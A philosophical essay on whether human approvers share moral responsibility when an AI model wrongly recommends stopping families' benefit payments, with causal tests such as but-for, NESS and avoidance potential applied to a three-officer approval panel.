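The argument is persuasive about the agency but less persuasive in general. Suppose that Königs's lone engineer takes every reasonable precaution and her vehicle still injures someone. She worked alone, so this can't be a problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda could call it an ordinary accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, but that would deny the gap instead of reducing it to something else.

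Llorca Albareda acknowledges that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, namely the large databases and the criteria used in training, and that it is spreading to more places than other technologies. For example, someone at the agency may have chosen to train the model on families whom investigators had already suspected, a choice that no one in an office without a model would have had to answer for.

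Even if the problem is collective, there may be no collective solution. Isaac Taylor's *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines whether philosophical models of collective responsibility can fill the gap, and finds that they are of limited use. Some don't apply to the use of AI, and where there is collective responsibility of the relevant kind, it isn't enough to remove the drawbacks that people associate with having nobody responsible. This is compatible with Llorca Albareda's dilemma, which classifies the problem without offering a solution. Suppose a court holds the benefits agency responsible and orders it to repay the families. The families get their money, but the analyst and the officers may have no more reason to be careful than before.

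Wood (2024) replies to Taylor that in almost every military case, a human is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon and for what follows. Sparrow would dispute that the human is responsible for what follows if the weapon chose its own targets. Wood's point is persuasive for a benefits model, because somebody decided to use it and probably saw the test results first.

### What the approver's signature changes

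Matthias considered human approval as a solution and dismissed it, although it seems to supply what he said was missing, a person who sees the machine's output before it takes effect and can stop it. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he says, nobody would need the machine. He also thinks that people can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or that works too fast for them, and that supervision is sometimes impossible because it costs too much. The benefits agency has officers who could read the files, but if it bought the model so that they wouldn't have to, its approvers are in much the same position as the missing pathologist.

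Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma only until the pace of battle made it impractical. He also saw a difficulty with approval itself. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display in which an AI system has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear whether we can hold the pilot responsible for shooting down the wrong aircraft, even though he decided to fire.

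*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his confidently diagnoses it as benign. He defers to the system, perhaps because he has disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

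The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would trace responsibility to whoever chose to delegate the task. If a hospital uses AI to run a lottery for scarce resources, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. That seems right about lotteries, because the staff know exactly what they are delegating, but it doesn't show that the radiologist deserves blame. He had control, since he could have recommended the biopsy anyway, but he had no good reason to believe that this was a case where the system was wrong and he was right.

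Whether approval closes the gap therefore depends on what the approver could know and do. The following three versions of officer A's situation illustrate this. They assume for now that her decision alone determines whether the payment stops.

In one version, A has half an hour to review the file, which contains a letter showing that the income record belongs to someone else. She approves the decision without opening the file. She could have refused, and her ignorance is her own fault. This case has no responsibility gap, because nothing about the model prevented her from finding the mistake.

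In another, A has four minutes and a screen that shows only a name and a score. She can still refuse, but nothing on the screen distinguishes this recommendation from the correct ones. She can be sure of never approving a wrong one only if she refuses every file, which would leave the agency unable to stop any payment. Matthias's lift manufacturer was in the same position, because he could decide whether to sell lifts but had no control over whether one of them would strand an executive. The gap has moved from the people who made the model to the person who approved its output. Blaming her anyway would be the injustice that Sparrow feared for the commanding officer.

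Other people may still be to blame. A's manager gave her the four minutes and the uninformative screen. If he knew that no officer could find an error that way, he was as careless as Königs's engineer. A may share some blame if she realised that her checks were useless and never told anyone.

Only the remaining version might contain a real gap. The agency tested the model thoroughly, A read the file carefully, and the model is usually more accurate than she is. No reasonable check would have revealed the mistake. In that case nobody is to blame, and people will disagree about whether to call it a responsibility gap or bad luck. This could easily happen to one family, but it is much less likely to happen to a thousand in the same way, because the agency would learn from successful appeals that something was wrong.

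An institution might still hope that a signature settles who is responsible, because the approver has *taken* responsibility by signing. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener considers the related idea that people could become responsible for harm caused by AI simply by performing a certain speech act. Da Silva reports that Kiener objects to filling gaps by appeal to a person's role, because a chief executive or commander who isn't blameworthy can't take on the blame, and if she is blameworthy, there was no gap to fill. Kiener proposes instead that some people can take responsibility afterwards and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. But the philosopher David Enoch, whose work Kiener draws on, believes that nobody can choose to be blameworthy.

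So a signature can commit an approver to explaining a decision or helping to put it right, but it can't make her blameworthy for an error she had no means of detecting. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals and developers to share responsibility voluntarily for harms that are not, strictly speaking, their fault. But an officer who must sign to keep her job isn't really accepting responsibility voluntarily.

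On the panel, A has less control than in any of these versions, because B and C can outvote her.

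## Contributing to a harm without being necessary or sufficient for it

Officer A is right that her refusal would have changed nothing, but she may still have caused the family's loss. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several accounts of causation under which a person can cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

### The but-for test

Robertson (2009) describes how courts apply the but-for test to negligence. They imagine the defendant behaving just well enough not to be negligent, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the injury would probably still have happened. If so, the negligence did not cause it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1975 of the test's "virtual universality".

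Suppose, then, that A had found the error in the file and refused. B and C would still have approved, so the payment would still have stopped, and A's approval was not a cause. The same is true of B's and C's approvals. No approval was enough by itself either, because the payment stops only if two officers approve.

The model's recommendation does pass the but-for test, since without it the officers would have had nothing to approve. So the test supports two excuses at once, "the model chose" and "my refusal would have changed nothing". But it does so only because there was one more approval than was needed. If C had refused, A and B would each have caused the loss. It is strange that a third officer's carelessness should mean that none of the officers caused it.

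The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this sort of reasoning was a mistake. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick 2021) retells one of his examples, which involves praise instead of blame. A hundred people are in a well that is filling with water, and the weight of four people on a platform would be enough to work the lift that brings the hundred out. Five people jump on, so no single one of them makes a difference. But if we would have praised four rescuers, it would be odd to praise nobody because a fifth joined in. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases like this, where there are more contributions than the outcome needs.

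### The NESS test

The but-for test asks whether an act was necessary given everything else that happened. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that this is too demanding and defend the NESS test instead. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the form that Wright gave it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), a condition caused an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that meets three requirements:

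1. All the conditions in the set really did occur before the outcome.
2. Together they were sufficient for the outcome.
3. Without the condition in question, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.

The legal philosophers Hart and Tony Honoré had stated a version of the test in 1959, and the idea goes back to John Stuart Mill. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars considered Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

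The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a close relative, the INUS condition. On his account, a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house needed something flammable nearby, and the house could have burned down in some other way, but the short circuit was a necessary part of what did burn it down. According to Braham and van Hees, Mackie's first version, in 1965, excluded overdetermination, and he later dropped that restriction. Tiefensee, in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, uses Mackie's account to address climate change and national elections, where one person's conduct seems to change nothing.

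To apply the NESS test to the three officers, take for granted the recommendation, the two-approval rule and the software that carries out the decision. Given those, three pairs of approvals were each sufficient to stop the payment:

- A's and B's
- A's and C's
- B's and C's

A belongs to two of these pairs. In the first, A and B both approved, and their two approvals were enough together. B's approval alone would not have been, so A's approval passes the test and was a cause of the family's loss. C also approved, but a sufficient set doesn't have to include everything that happened. B and C each belong to two pairs as well, so all three officers contributed.

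Braham and van Hees use an example with the same structure. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk that takes two people to lift, and all three lift it. Each walker belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the trunk, so each helped to cause the rescue. In a larger case from Wright, five units of pollution are enough to injure someone, and seven people release one unit each. Twenty-one different groups of five could have caused the injury, and each polluter belongs to fifteen of them.

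The same reasoning applies to the thousand families. Under the NESS test, all three thousand approvals contributed, so nobody needs to work out which were surplus.

A signature doesn't stop a payment in the way that fire burns down a house, since only the agency's rules connect them. Braham and van Hees accept this difference but still apply the test, because rules and conventions can make an outcome depend on what people do, just as laws of nature can.

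### Changing the facts

If A and B approve and C refuses, the approvals of A and B are the only sufficient pair. Each approval is necessary for the loss, so A and B both cause it under both the but-for test and the NESS test. C's refusal is not a cause under either test.

Now suppose that the payment will stop whatever the officers do. There are two ways this could happen, and they have different results.

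In one version of the case, the software stops the payment as soon as the model recommends it and keeps the officers' signatures only as a record. The recommendation and the software are sufficient for the loss without any approval, and the approvals can't form a sufficient set of their own because nothing in the agency responds to them. So A's signature contributed nothing to the loss, although it may have misled the family into thinking somebody had checked the decision.

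In the other, the software waits for two approvals but stops the payment at midnight if it hasn't received them. All three officers approve by three in the afternoon, and the payment stops then. Here the approvals did cause the loss. In Wright's example of the poisoned tea, one man poisons a victim's tea, and another shoots the victim dead just before he drinks it. The poison would have been part of a sufficient set only if the victim had drunk the tea. So the gunman is a cause of the death and the poisoner is not, even though the poison would have killed the victim anyway. The midnight rule is like the poison, because the approvals stopped the payment before the rule took effect.

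The test could give the wrong result if we applied it to people's plans. Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who plans to shoot a victim only if a second assassin hasn't already poisoned him. The poisoner strikes first, so the gunman never fires. If we count the gunman's plan as one of the conditions, it guarantees the victim's death, and the gunman is wrongly classed as a cause. They conclude that we should apply the test to what people actually did. The midnight rule is also a conditional plan, so the agency can't use it to show that the officers' approvals contributed nothing.

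The order of the approvals can also matter. Wright says that if five units of pollution injure someone before the other two arrive, the last two are not causes. By the same reasoning, if the software stops the payment on receiving the second approval, an officer who approves an hour later contributes nothing. If the agency waits for all three forms before counting them, each approval contributes equally. Nick, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, makes this point about elections and admits that it makes a voter's causal responsibility depend on how officials count the votes.

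The officer who approved late is still open to criticism. Nick thinks we can blame a voter whose vote arrived too late to matter, because she couldn't have been sure it would be too late. A larger majority can also do harm by giving a bad politician a stronger mandate. Similarly, a third approval might persuade an appeals officer that the case was clear.

### Why a contribution is not enough for blame

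The model's recommendation also passes the NESS test. So do the agency's decision to buy the model and the work of the clerk who first set up the family's payment, because the payment had to exist before anyone could stop it. Contributing to a harm is therefore not enough for blame, since the clerk contributed only by helping the family.

The same is true of ordinary crimes. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives the example of a terrorist who blows up a lecture hall. An administrator assigned the room, the lecturer directed the students into it, and the students went in. All of them contributed to the deaths, but we can easily identify the terrorist as the one responsible.

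Contributing to a harm does not always create a duty to compensate the people harmed. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, imagines a neighbourhood where so many people switch to a new supermarket that the old shopkeepers go out of business and may fall into poverty. The shoppers' choices caused this fairly directly. Jubb thinks society as a whole should help the shopkeepers, including people who never shopped there, so the shoppers owe them no more than anyone else does.

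Braham and van Hees make causal contribution one of three conditions for responsibility. The person must also have chosen autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, which they assess partly by asking whether another option might have kept her from being a cause. The NESS test therefore removes only one of A's defences. It also doesn't support the defence that the model chose. Every sufficient set includes the model's recommendation, but each also includes at least two approvals, and the recommendation being a cause doesn't stop the approvals from being causes too.

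A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why an unnecessary contribution should matter. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) raises this doubt about Goldman, who argues that people who vote for a winning candidate deserve credit or blame for the victory even if it didn't need their votes. The paper grants that such voters contribute, but questions whether this matters much morally. The best reply is that we would thank all three walkers in the rescue example. However, we might be thanking them for their willingness to help, which a fourth walker who couldn't find room to grip the trunk would also have shown. The example supports the NESS test only if the three who lifted the trunk did something the fourth didn't, namely rescue the jogger. I think most people would say they did.

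### Parfit on what people do together

Parfit's own solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose that X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot alone made a difference, but the victim would have lived if both had acted differently, so X and Y together killed him.

Parfit said that the people who together harm someone are the *smallest* group whose acting differently would have prevented the harm. If Fred Astaire was dancing nearby when X and Y killed someone, the victim would have lived had all three acted differently. But Astaire is not in the smallest group, because the victim would also have lived had just X and Y acted differently.

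Unfortunately, it also excludes the three officers. The family would have kept its payment if any two of them had refused, so the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C tie for smallest group. Because no single group is the smallest, Parfit's rule implies that the officers did not together harm the family. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) discusses a case with the same structure, in which three people stand on a platform and a hundred miners die if two or more do so.

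One repair is to allow ties and say that each pair of officers harmed the family, but then the three officers as a whole did not. The philosopher Neil Feit instead combines the tied groups into one, so that all three officers together harmed the family. Jedenheim Edling thinks a defender of the first repair could explain away its odd result, and argues that Feit's account fails in other cases. Feit's verdict is more natural for the officers, but it concerns what they did together, so we would still need a reason to hold A responsible for her part. The NESS test supplies a causal link for each officer separately.

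Parfit himself later withdrew the argument in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He held that we never need to appeal to what people together do. When we decide how to act or whom to blame, he thought, we should ask what each person had reason to believe at the time, and whether her act had the best expected results.

This works well for A if she signs without knowing what the others will do. Suppose that B and C each approve nine wrong recommendations in ten, independently of each other. The chance that exactly one of them approves this one is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. In those cases A's vote decides whether the family keeps its money, which is a good reason to spend a few minutes on the file. That her refusal would have changed nothing is something she can know only afterwards. (If the same misleading screen fools all three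 officers, their mistakes aren't independent and the chance is smaller.)

But suppose A can see that B and C have already approved and that nobody will reconsider. Her refusal then has no chance of saving the payment, so on Parfit's later view its expected effects on the family give her no reason to refuse. Anyone who thinks she should still refuse to approve a decision she knows is wrong needs another explanation.

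### Nefsky on helping

Julia Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She often uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, too little for him to feel, but enough pints will relieve his thirst.

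*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out Nefsky's conditions for an act to make progress towards an outcome even if it makes no difference by itself. At the time of acting, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people act in this way, and also possible that it will happen partly because enough people do. When both conditions hold, someone who adds a pint of water to a supply shared among many thirsty men makes progress towards relieving their thirst.

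When A is the first to sign, both conditions hold. The payment might continue because there are too few approvals, or stop because there are enough, so her approval helps to stop it. But Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, also argues that not every causal contribution helps, because some are superfluous. Asker illustrates this with passengers who bail water out of a ship that has infallible automatic pumps. If the passengers remove enough water before the pumps start, they are part of what saved the ship, even though the pumps would have saved it without them.

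So Nefsky's account is stricter than the NESS test. The following table shows whether A's approval counts as contributing to the family's loss under Nefsky's account, the NESS test and the but-for test.

| Situation | But-for test | NESS test | Nefsky's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve, and A signs first | No | Yes | Yes |
| A signs first, B approves and C refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
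| All three approve, A signs last, and the agency counts the forms together | No | Yes | No |
| All three approve by three o'clock, but the software would have acted at midnight | No | Yes | No |
| The software ignores the approvals | No | No | No |

Asker mainly objects that the reasons Nefsky identifies can be very weak. Their strength depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the person could contribute, and how open the outcome still is. Someone deciding whether to buy meat can make only a tiny contribution to a result that may depend far more on legislation. Nefsky could reply that helping gives people a strong reason by default, but Asker answers that a defender of expected effects could say the same about any small chance of making a difference.

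This objection is less serious for the officers than for shoppers, because A supplies one of only two approvals the agency needs, and the family may lose its income. Still, if B and C approve almost everything, the outcome is nearly settled before A opens the file, and her reason to refuse is weaker. It would be perverse if working among careless colleagues gave each officer less reason to be careful. Kahn prefers a duty of restraint based on Nefsky's account to one based on Parfit's because it is more likely to protect people when many others can be expected to ignore their duties, but that advantage disappears once the others' carelessness has settled the result.

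Nefsky's account also addresses a different question from the family's. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) tries to explain why people should act well while the outcome is still open. She says it is a separate problem why anyone should avoid being a cause of a harm that is already inevitable. Her example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research that somebody else will do if he refuses. An officer who signs last is in George's position, and Nefsky doesn't claim that helping explains what is wrong with the officer's signature.

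### Causation as production

Other philosophers think of causing something as producing it. On this view, an act is a cause if a process leads from it to the outcome, as when one billiard ball strikes another, regardless of what would have happened without the act. Each officer's approval sends a signal to the software, the software adds it to the count, and the count stops the payment, so all three approvals produced the loss. Goldman's account of voting is similar. He treats votes as forces that push for or against a candidate, and a vote for the winner pushes even if the winner didn't need it.

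An act can feed into a process without mattering to its outcome. Nefsky describes two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another ten, which buys three bars. A third adds a quarter, but $15.25 still buys only three bars. Nefsky uses the example against the proposal that merely adding to the relevant quantity gives people a moral reason to act, but it is just as much a problem for the view that production by itself matters morally. The NESS test handles the example better, because the quarter isn't a necessary part of any set of payments that buys three bars.

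Production accounts also have trouble with people who do nothing. Suppose the agency changes its procedure so that payments stop automatically unless two officers object within an hour, and all three officers ignore the file. No signal passes from them to the software, so they seem to have produced nothing. Yet the family has as much reason to complain about them as about officers who approved without looking. The philosopher Phil Dowe denies that omissions are genuine causes but says they can be "quasi-causes", which he thinks is enough for responsibility. That gives the right answer here, but it means people can be responsible for outcomes that they didn't, strictly speaking, cause.

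### Sartorio on responsibility without causation

Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't cause, even if omissions are causes. In her example, a chemical plant will explode unless two workers, who are in separate rooms and can't communicate, each press a button at the same moment. Both know what they are supposed to do, but both keep reading their magazines, and the plant explodes.

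In a second version, there is only one worker. A machine is supposed to press the other button, but the button sticks. The worker doesn't know this and keeps reading, and the plant explodes. Sartorio argues as follows:

1. In the version with two workers, each is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each one's wrongdoing would excuse the other, although the plant exploded only because they both behaved badly.
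2. In the version with the stuck button, the worker's failure to press hers did not cause the explosion, because pressing it would have achieved nothing.
3. Whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button makes no difference to what the worker caused. If two rocks hit a window together, it doesn't matter to what one thrower caused whether another person or a catapult threw the other rock.
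4. So neither worker's failure caused the explosion in the first version either, and yet each is responsible for it.

A defender of the NESS test would reject the second step. Given the leak, one unpressed button was enough for an explosion, so each failure was a needed part of a sufficient set, whether or not the other button was stuck. Sartorio acknowledges that theories based on sufficiency tend to have this result, but thinks it leads to absurdity. If failing to act can cause an outcome that the act would have prevented only if some other obstacle had also been absent, then almost any omission causes almost anything that follows. Her failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would be a cause of a plant's death in Argentina, because somebody might have been disposed to fly there and water it if she had carried one.

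This is a serious problem for the NESS test as applied to omissions. Braham and van Hees can limit it, because they decide whose conduct and which options to examine before they apply the test. An inquiry into why a plant died would include the neighbour who promised to water it and leave out the Queen of England. But they admit that this choice depends on prior moral expectations, so we can't use the test alone to decide who belongs in the inquiry.

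Sartorio proposes instead that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she is responsible for *something* that caused it, which needn't be her own act or omission. The fact that the workers didn't both press their buttons caused the explosion. Each is partly responsible for that fact, and therefore for the explosion. When the button sticks, the same fact causes the explosion, but the worker isn't responsible for that fact, because a mechanical failure was enough to bring it about.

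Her argument concerns omissions, although she believes there are similar cases involving acts. Applied to the officers, it would let us accept Collins's view that the payment stopped because at least two officers approved, and that A's own signature was not the cause. A could still share responsibility for the fact that at least two approved, so proving that she wasn't a cause would not clear her.

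However, the argument applies only if the officers behaved badly. Sartorio holds the workers responsible for their joint failure because it depended entirely on their wrongdoing. If A, B and C all read the file carefully and couldn't have found the error, her argument gives no reason to hold any of them responsible.

Sartorio's view also has an uncomfortable consequence for offices that replace reviewers with software. Suppose a payment continues only if both A and a second reviewer object, and A doesn't bother to look. If the second reviewer is a colleague who doesn't look either, Sartorio would hold A partly responsible for the family's loss. If it is an automatic checker that has crashed, she would hold A responsible only for not trying to prevent the loss. A was equally careless in both cases, and Sartorio attributes the difference to moral luck. She notes that someone who rejects this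 kind of luck could hold the worker responsible in both of her cases. The reason the checker crashed may also matter. If a manager had ignored warnings about it, the loss again resulted from two people's neglect, and A could no longer use the machine's failure as an excuse.

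## Whether the approver could have avoided contributing

Officer A might accept that her approval was one of the causes of the family's loss but object that she couldn't have prevented it, because B and C were going to approve anyway. Braham and van Hees think this objection is irrelevant, because their account requires only that A could have avoided being a cause of the payment's stopping, even if she couldn't have saved the payment.

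### The three conditions

Braham and van Hees hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if:

1. her conduct resulted from an autonomous choice;
2. her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome; and
3. she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They set a low standard for autonomy. Someone who gives in to a threat meets it, because she weighs her options and takes the one she prefers, but a sleepwalker does not. For causation they use the NESS test, which all three approvals pass if the agency counts the forms together. They also assume that everyone knows what each combination of choices would lead to, so their verdict applies to A only if she knew, or should have known, that the recommendation was wrong. If these conditions are met, A's responsibility depends on whether she had an opportunity to do otherwise.

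Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the thesis that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were at some point able to act otherwise. A easily meets this requirement, since she could have refused. She doesn't meet the stricter requirement that she could have prevented the *outcome*. Braham and van Hees set an intermediate requirement, that another act would have given her a better chance of not being a cause.

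### Avoidance potential

They call this chance the avoidance potential of an act. In their 2009 draft, they measure it by listing what the other people might do and counting the cases in which the act would not make the agent a cause of the outcome. B and C can vote in four ways.

| How B and C vote | If A approves | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | The payment stops and A is a cause | The payment stops but A is not a cause |
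| Only B approves | The payment stops and A is a cause | The payment continues |
| Only C approves | The payment stops and A is a cause | The payment continues |
| Neither approves | The payment continues | The payment continues |

A avoids being a cause of the loss in all four cases if she refuses, but in only one if she approves. If both her colleagues approve, the payment is stopped even if she refuses, but she isn't a cause because their two approvals are enough. Refusing therefore has the higher avoidance potential, and if it was reasonable to ask her to refuse, she is responsible for the loss.

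The excuse "they would have approved anyway" fails because it only means that the first row of the table was the actual case, and refusing is still better than approving in that row. The 2009 draft counts only the cases that could realistically happen, given what the others want and how they can be expected to behave. If B and C approve everything, only the first row remains, where approving scores zero and refusing scores one.

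Later versions replace the count with probabilities. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees add up the probabilities of all the cases in which the act would not make the agent a cause. Suppose again that B and C each independently approve nine wrong recommendations in ten. If A approves, she avoids being a cause only when both of them refuse, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If she refuses, her probability of avoiding it is 1.

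Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, object to considering a person's beliefs about other people when assessing responsibility. Each soldier in a firing squad can say that somebody else was very likely to shoot, and they think this should not reduce his responsibility. This is a good objection to theories that measure responsibility by how much the soldier changed the victim's chances. It has little force against avoidance potential, because a soldier who doesn't fire is certain not to be a cause, however likely the others are to fire. A's beliefs about her colleagues could clear her only if she was sure that *both* would refuse, and no officer in an office that approves nearly everything could reasonably be sure of that.

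Braham and van Hees make the same point with an example they call Two Snipers. Two assassins have the same victim in their sights and must decide at the same moment whether to fire. Sniper 2 wants to be the one who shoots the victim and will fire whatever happens. Both fire. Sniper 1 could not have saved the victim, but he could have held his fire and had no part in the death, so he is responsible for it. He would still be responsible if he, too, had always been going to shoot, because we take the other person's firm intentions as given when we work out what could have happened, but not the agent's own. For the same reason, an officer who has approved every file for three years can't argue that she could never have refused.

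One of Braham and van Hees's own examples fits their definition less well. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One friend has tickets for a Bob Dylan concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go, so Joan and the second friend end up at the cinema. Braham and van Hees think it would be odd to hold Joan responsible for the three not being at the wedding together, since her friends' plans had ruled it out. But if she had gone alone, she would not have been a cause of their not being there together, so the definition seems to hold her responsible. They could say that nobody could reasonably expect her to go alone. Without that reply, if her friends' plans excuse Joan, it's hard to see why B's and C's plans don't excuse A. I think the cases feel different mainly because A had a duty to check the file, while Joan had no duty to bring the group together.

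### An officer who would lose her job

An alternative counts against a person only if it was reasonable to expect her to take it. Braham and van Hees imagine a carjacker who threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, and who says he will use it in a bank robbery. The driver gives it up, and innocent people are injured in the robbery. The driver could have avoided contributing by refusing, but nobody could reasonably expect him to risk his life to do so. Similarly, driving a petrol-hungry car is easier to excuse when the driver is taking his wife to hospital to give birth than when he is driving for fun.

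Suppose the agency dismisses any officer who refuses a recommendation. A still chooses autonomously when she approves, and her approval is still a cause. Her only defence is that refusing would have been too great a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* notes that circumstances can leave people with alternatives so limited that praise and blame are no longer appropriate. It also mentions the idea in criminal law that the accused must have had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid" the act.

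Braham and van Hees deliberately offer no theory of which alternatives are reasonable, but they do say that it can depend on what other people are doing. Telling a lie may be reasonable if it is the only way to stop others from committing a serious wrong, and not otherwise. This is awkward for their treatment of A. If B or C might refuse, A's refusal could save a family's income, and perhaps we can expect her to risk her job for that. If both have already approved, she would lose her job only to keep her name off a decision that will go ahead regardless, which is much more to ask. So A can't deny that she was involved by saying that her refusal would have changed nothing, but she can use that fact as part of an argument that refusing was too much to ask.

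This version of the excuse applies only to people who risked a serious loss by refusing, so it does not cover an officer who approved because refusing required a longer form.

Even an officer who fears dismissal may have other options. Braham and van Hees discuss herders who ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many cattle. Nobody can expect a herder to keep all his animals at home if his family would starve, but he may be able to bring fewer. Similarly, A might ask for more time or ask to be taken off the file. Approving with a note of her doubts wouldn't raise her avoidance potential, because the software would still count her approval. The note might help the family on appeal, though.

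It also matters how far back we look. Braham and van Hees point out that a committee member who voted against a decision may look blameless if we consider only the vote, but less so if the committee could not have met without her agreeing to join it. If A took the job knowing that the agency dismissed people for refusing, she had an earlier opportunity to avoid contributing, by turning the job down. How much that counts against her depends on what other work she could have found. The manager who introduced the dismissal rule had a better alternative, which was not to introduce it.

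### Plans that depend on what others do

So far A has had two options, approving and refusing. Many approvers follow something more like a rule, such as "approve whatever the model recommends". Game theorists call this a conditional strategy, because the person's action depends on something else. The NESS test handles such strategies badly. In the earlier case of the assassin who planned to shoot only if nobody had poisoned the victim, his plan counted as a cause because it guaranteed the death, even though he never fired.

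An approver's rule can lead to the same mistake. Suppose A's rule is to approve whatever the model recommends, and the software asks the officers one at a time until it has two approvals. B and C approve, so the payment stops and the file never reaches A. Given the recommendation, A's rule and B's approval together guaranteed that the payment would stop, because A would have approved if C had refused. B's approval alone did not guarantee this, so A's rule passes the NESS test, and A counts as a cause of a loss she never heard about.

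The solution is again to test what people actually did. A did nothing to this file, so she isn't a cause, although her way of working is just as careless as if the file had reached her.

The same remedy prevents officers from using their rules as an excuse. An officer who signed might say that she made no decision about this family, because she had decided months earlier to follow the model. But she still pressed the button, and we are testing that act. Looking at her rule makes her position worse. It may be unreasonable to ask an officer to refuse every file, but if the agency gave her time to read, she could have adopted the rule "read the file, and refuse if it looks wrong", which has a higher avoidance potential for wrongful decisions than following the model.

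### Beckers's criticism

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) accepts the spirit of this account, but Beckers thinks the problem with plans is more fundamental. Philosophers generally take causes to be events or omissions, and a conditional plan is neither. Beckers tests the account on a version of Frankfurt's case in which Jones poisons Smith for his own reasons, unaware that Black would otherwise have manipulated him into shooting Smith. Because Braham and van Hees treat Black's plan as a possible cause of the death, their account counts both men as causes, though Black only watched. They reply that the case is about Jones, so the result for Black doesn't matter. Beckers answers that nobody can defend a theory by looking only at its sensible results.

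Beckers also objects that their model connects each person's choice directly to the outcome, with no intermediate steps. The agency's case involves many such steps. If A approves only because she fears dismissal, the manager's rule leads to her approval, which helps stop the payment. The manager's role is easy to miss in a model without these steps, because two approvals stop a payment whatever the reasons behind them.

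Beckers's replacement is the *counterfactual NESS* definition. An act caused an outcome if both of the following are true:

1. A chain leads from the act to the outcome, in which each link is a NESS cause of the next.
2. The person had an alternative that would *not* have led to the same outcome through the same links, or through some of them.

The manager's rule qualifies. It led A to approve, which helped to stop the payment. Without the rule, A would have refused. B and C would still have stopped the payment, but A's refusal would not have contributed to stopping it.

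The second clause is needed because chains alone give absurd results. Suppose two assassins are aiming at the same victim, and the first is slightly faster. If he fires, the victim will collapse before the second bullet arrives. He doesn't fire, and the second assassin kills the victim. The first assassin's restraint is a NESS cause of no first bullet knocking the victim down, which is a NESS cause of the second bullet hitting the victim, which kills him. By the chain alone, the first assassin caused the death by not shooting. The second clause excludes this result because, if the first assassin had fired, he would also have caused the death, through his own bullet, and whether that bullet hits is already one of the links in the chain.

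An agency could easily produce a case like this by using a tie-breaker. Suppose that C sees a file only if A and B disagree. A reads the file, spots the error and refuses. B approves, so the file goes to C, who also approves, and the payment stops. A's refusal is a NESS cause of the file going to C and so, through the chain of causes, of the family's loss. It would be wrong to tell her that she caused the loss. On Beckers's definition her refusal isn't a cause, because if she had approved, her approval and B's would have stopped the payment directly.

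Beckers also disagrees with Braham and van Hees about what a responsible person should try to do. They think she should reduce her chance of being a cause of the harm, while Beckers thinks she should first reduce the chance of the harm itself. Beckers uses the example of a bomb with two switches to show that these aims can conflict. An assassin believes there is a 60 per cent chance that his partner will turn on the other switch, which would set off the bomb by itself. If the assassin turns on his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode. But an extra detonator fires if only the partner's switch is on, so leaving his own switch off would make him one of the causes of that explosion. Turning it on therefore gives him a 40 per cent chance of being a cause, and leaving it off a 60 per cent chance. He would maximise his avoidance potential by turning his switch on, even though this guarantees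 the explosion.

Beckers therefore ranks making an outcome less likely above avoiding being a cause of it. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that an alternative would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to be a cause. A is responsible whether she was unsure how B and C would vote or certain that both would approve. In the first case, refusing would have made the harm to the family less likely. In the second, refusing would have made no difference to the family, but A would not have been a cause of the harm.

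The second possibility separates Beckers from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which measures blame by how much the person raised the probability of the outcome. If each of the three officers is certain that the other two will approve, none of them raises that probability, so by this measure nobody is to blame. Beckers rightly finds this unacceptable, since the officers would be blameless only because each expected the others to act badly.

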